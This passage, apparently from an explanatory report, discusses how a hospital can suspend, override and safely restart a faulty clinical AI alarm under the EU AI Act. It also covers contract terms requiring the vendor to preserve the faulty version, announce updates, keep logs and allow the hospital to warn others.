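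Article 26 leaves less room for this calculation. It requires the hospital to suspend use if the hospital has reason to think the alarm may present a risk, and makes no explicit exception for cases where stopping is more dangerous. But EU product law defines such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so a hospital without spare nurses could argue that a weak alarm is better than none. It would be safer to make that argument to the regulator immediately, in the message that reports the fault.

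Someone must also have the authority to act at any hour. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart. Here, any nurse or doctor should be able to override an alert, and a named senior doctor on every shift should be able to suspend the alarm. The vendor's assurance alone should not be enough to restart the alarm. The hospital can first rerun the 500 records and have the repaired version calculate scores for a few weeks without showing them to staff.

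The vendor may want to repair the fault overnight and say little about it. That would help the hospital's patients but could destroy the evidence of what went wrong and how long the fault had existed elsewhere. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep a copy of the faulty version and announce every update. It should also require logs to be kept longer than the legal minimum, because a fault may have begun eight months ago, and logs kept for only six months would miss its start.

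If the vendor doesn't answer, the regulator can investigate and eventually force a correction or recall. The 15-working-day limit applies only after the regulator has found a breach, and Article 79 sets no deadline for the investigation. For weeks or months, the hospital's own off switch may be the only one anybody uses, so it has to work without the vendor's cooperation, even if the alarm runs on the vendor's servers. The contract should also let the hospital warn others, because fifty more hospitals may be using the same faulty version.
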